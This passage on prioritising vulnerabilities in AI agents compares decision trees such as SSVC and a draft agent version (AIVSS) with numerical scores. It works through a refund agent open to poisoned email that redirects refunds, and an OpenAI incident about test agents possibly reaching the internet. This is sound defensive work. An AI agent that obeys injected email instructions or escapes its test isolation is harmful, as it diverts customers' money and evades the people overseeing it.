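The main alternative to a numerical score is a decision tree that leads directly to an action. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), as a hypothesis for others to test. It was designed to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a table gives an outcome for every combination of answers. In CISA's version, the outcomes range from "Track" (repairing the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repairing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders).

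OWASP is drafting a version for agents, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, alongside its numerical scores. The draft has three questions. This is how they might apply to the refund agent's weakness to poisoned email.

| Question | Possible answers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers using the weakness? | None, Public PoC, Active | Public PoC (proof of concept), because the method is well known |
| How much can the agent do? | Copilot, Specialist, Prime Mover | Specialist, because it acts alone within a narrow field |
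| How much could a compromise affect? | Contained, Significant, Critical | Significant, because it could cause a moderate loss in an important part of the business |

The outcome is "Out-of-Cycle", so the shop should make the repair before its next regular update. If credible public reports showed criminals using the method, the first answer would change to Active and the outcome to "Immediate". If a compromise could affect only one customer's data, the outcome would be "Scheduled". The process involves no multiplying or averaging, and the owner can see exactly which answer changed the priority.

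The draft is far from finished. A contributor with the username ahouseholder (2025) opened it as a proposal in November 2025 and marked it as a work in progress the following January. OWASP was still inviting contributions when it released version 0.8 in March 2026, and the draft's web page has a placeholder instead of an introduction. The proposal considers twelve characteristics of an agent, including Goal-Driven Planning, which OWASP has since dropped from its scores. Each characteristic has three possible answers, so a table of every combination would need 531,441 rows. The draft avoids this by sorting the characteristics into three groups, for the agent's power to act, its surroundings and its predictability. The results for the three groups determine whether the agent is a Copilot, a Specialist or a Prime Mover.

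This shortcut produces at least one contradiction. If a manager approved every refund, the agent would fit the draft's definition of a Copilot, whose actions are heavily constrained and require human oversight. But an assessor using the three groups, as CERT/CC recommends, could rate the agent's power as Constrained, its surroundings as Connected and its predictability as Uncertain, and the agent would then be a Specialist according to the table. The poisoned email would be Scheduled under the definition but Out-of-Cycle under the table.

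### What a tree gives up

A tree makes fewer distinctions than a score. A leak that would ruin the shop counts as Critical, but if the other two answers stay the same, the outcome is still Out-of-Cycle, as it is for the redirected refunds. Of the draft's 27 combinations, 11 lead to Out-of-Cycle, eight to Immediate and seven to Scheduled. Only one lets the company defer the repair. A busy team could easily have more Immediate findings than it can handle, and the tree wouldn't help it choose among them.

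Cox's criticism of risk matrices also applies to decision trees, because a risk matrix is a small decision tree with two questions. Any tree with broad answers can treat very different losses as equal. But decision trees don't imply a measured distance between outcomes, and people can argue more easily about whether an action is appropriate than about whether a score of 9.2 is.

Whoever fills in the table also decides how to weigh one consideration against another. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the process but advises them not to change the definitions of the questions or the available answers. Two companies could then compare their answers even if they acted on them differently.

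Some answers fit agents badly. "Active" requires credible public reporting, so a shop that had privately lost money to 40 redirected refunds would still have to choose Public PoC. CISA's version has no "unknown" answer, so analysts make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. That requires reliable historical evidence, which most agents don't have. CISA also lets analysts consider chains of flaws when judging whether attackers can automate an attack. The draft for agents leaves that question out, although chains are one of OWASP's reasons for scoring agents separately.

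The draft might not have helped OpenAI either. Suppose an assessor had listed "agents under test may reach the internet" as a weakness with no known exploitation, and rated the agents as Prime Movers. The outcome would have been Immediate if the assessor expected Critical damage, but Scheduled if the assessor trusted the isolation and chose Contained.

Another tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, avoids arithmetic by sorting findings, first by whether an assessor has confirmed that the agent has the relevant risk factor, then by CVSS severity. A Low flaw with a confirmed factor therefore ranks above a Critical flaw that nobody has evaluated. This order makes sense for repairs that are ready to begin, but it could leave the least understood agents until last. The tool labels the Critical flaw as needing evaluation, so a user could look for that label first.

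### Why use an imperfect order?

Defenders of scoring can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that a team with 200 findings and time to fix 20 has to choose which to fix first. Without a written method, it may start with the flaw that was in the news or the one a senior manager mentioned. A score should be compared with how the team would otherwise choose, not with a perfect estimate of risk. A method that puts four out of five pairs of findings in the right order may be a great improvement on choosing without one.

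Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices lead to better decisions. This lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer unaided judgement. People who rank threats by instinct can also overlook chains of threats, rely on old information and forget that attackers adapt, and they leave less of a record when they do.

That record is probably the best argument for an explicit score. OpenAI's account of the June alert gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice that the test didn't need to stop. A written reason, such as trust in the isolation, would have let a colleague ask when anybody had last tested it. A number alone wouldn't have prompted that question, but the answers behind the number might have, if somebody had the time to read them and the authority to stop the test.
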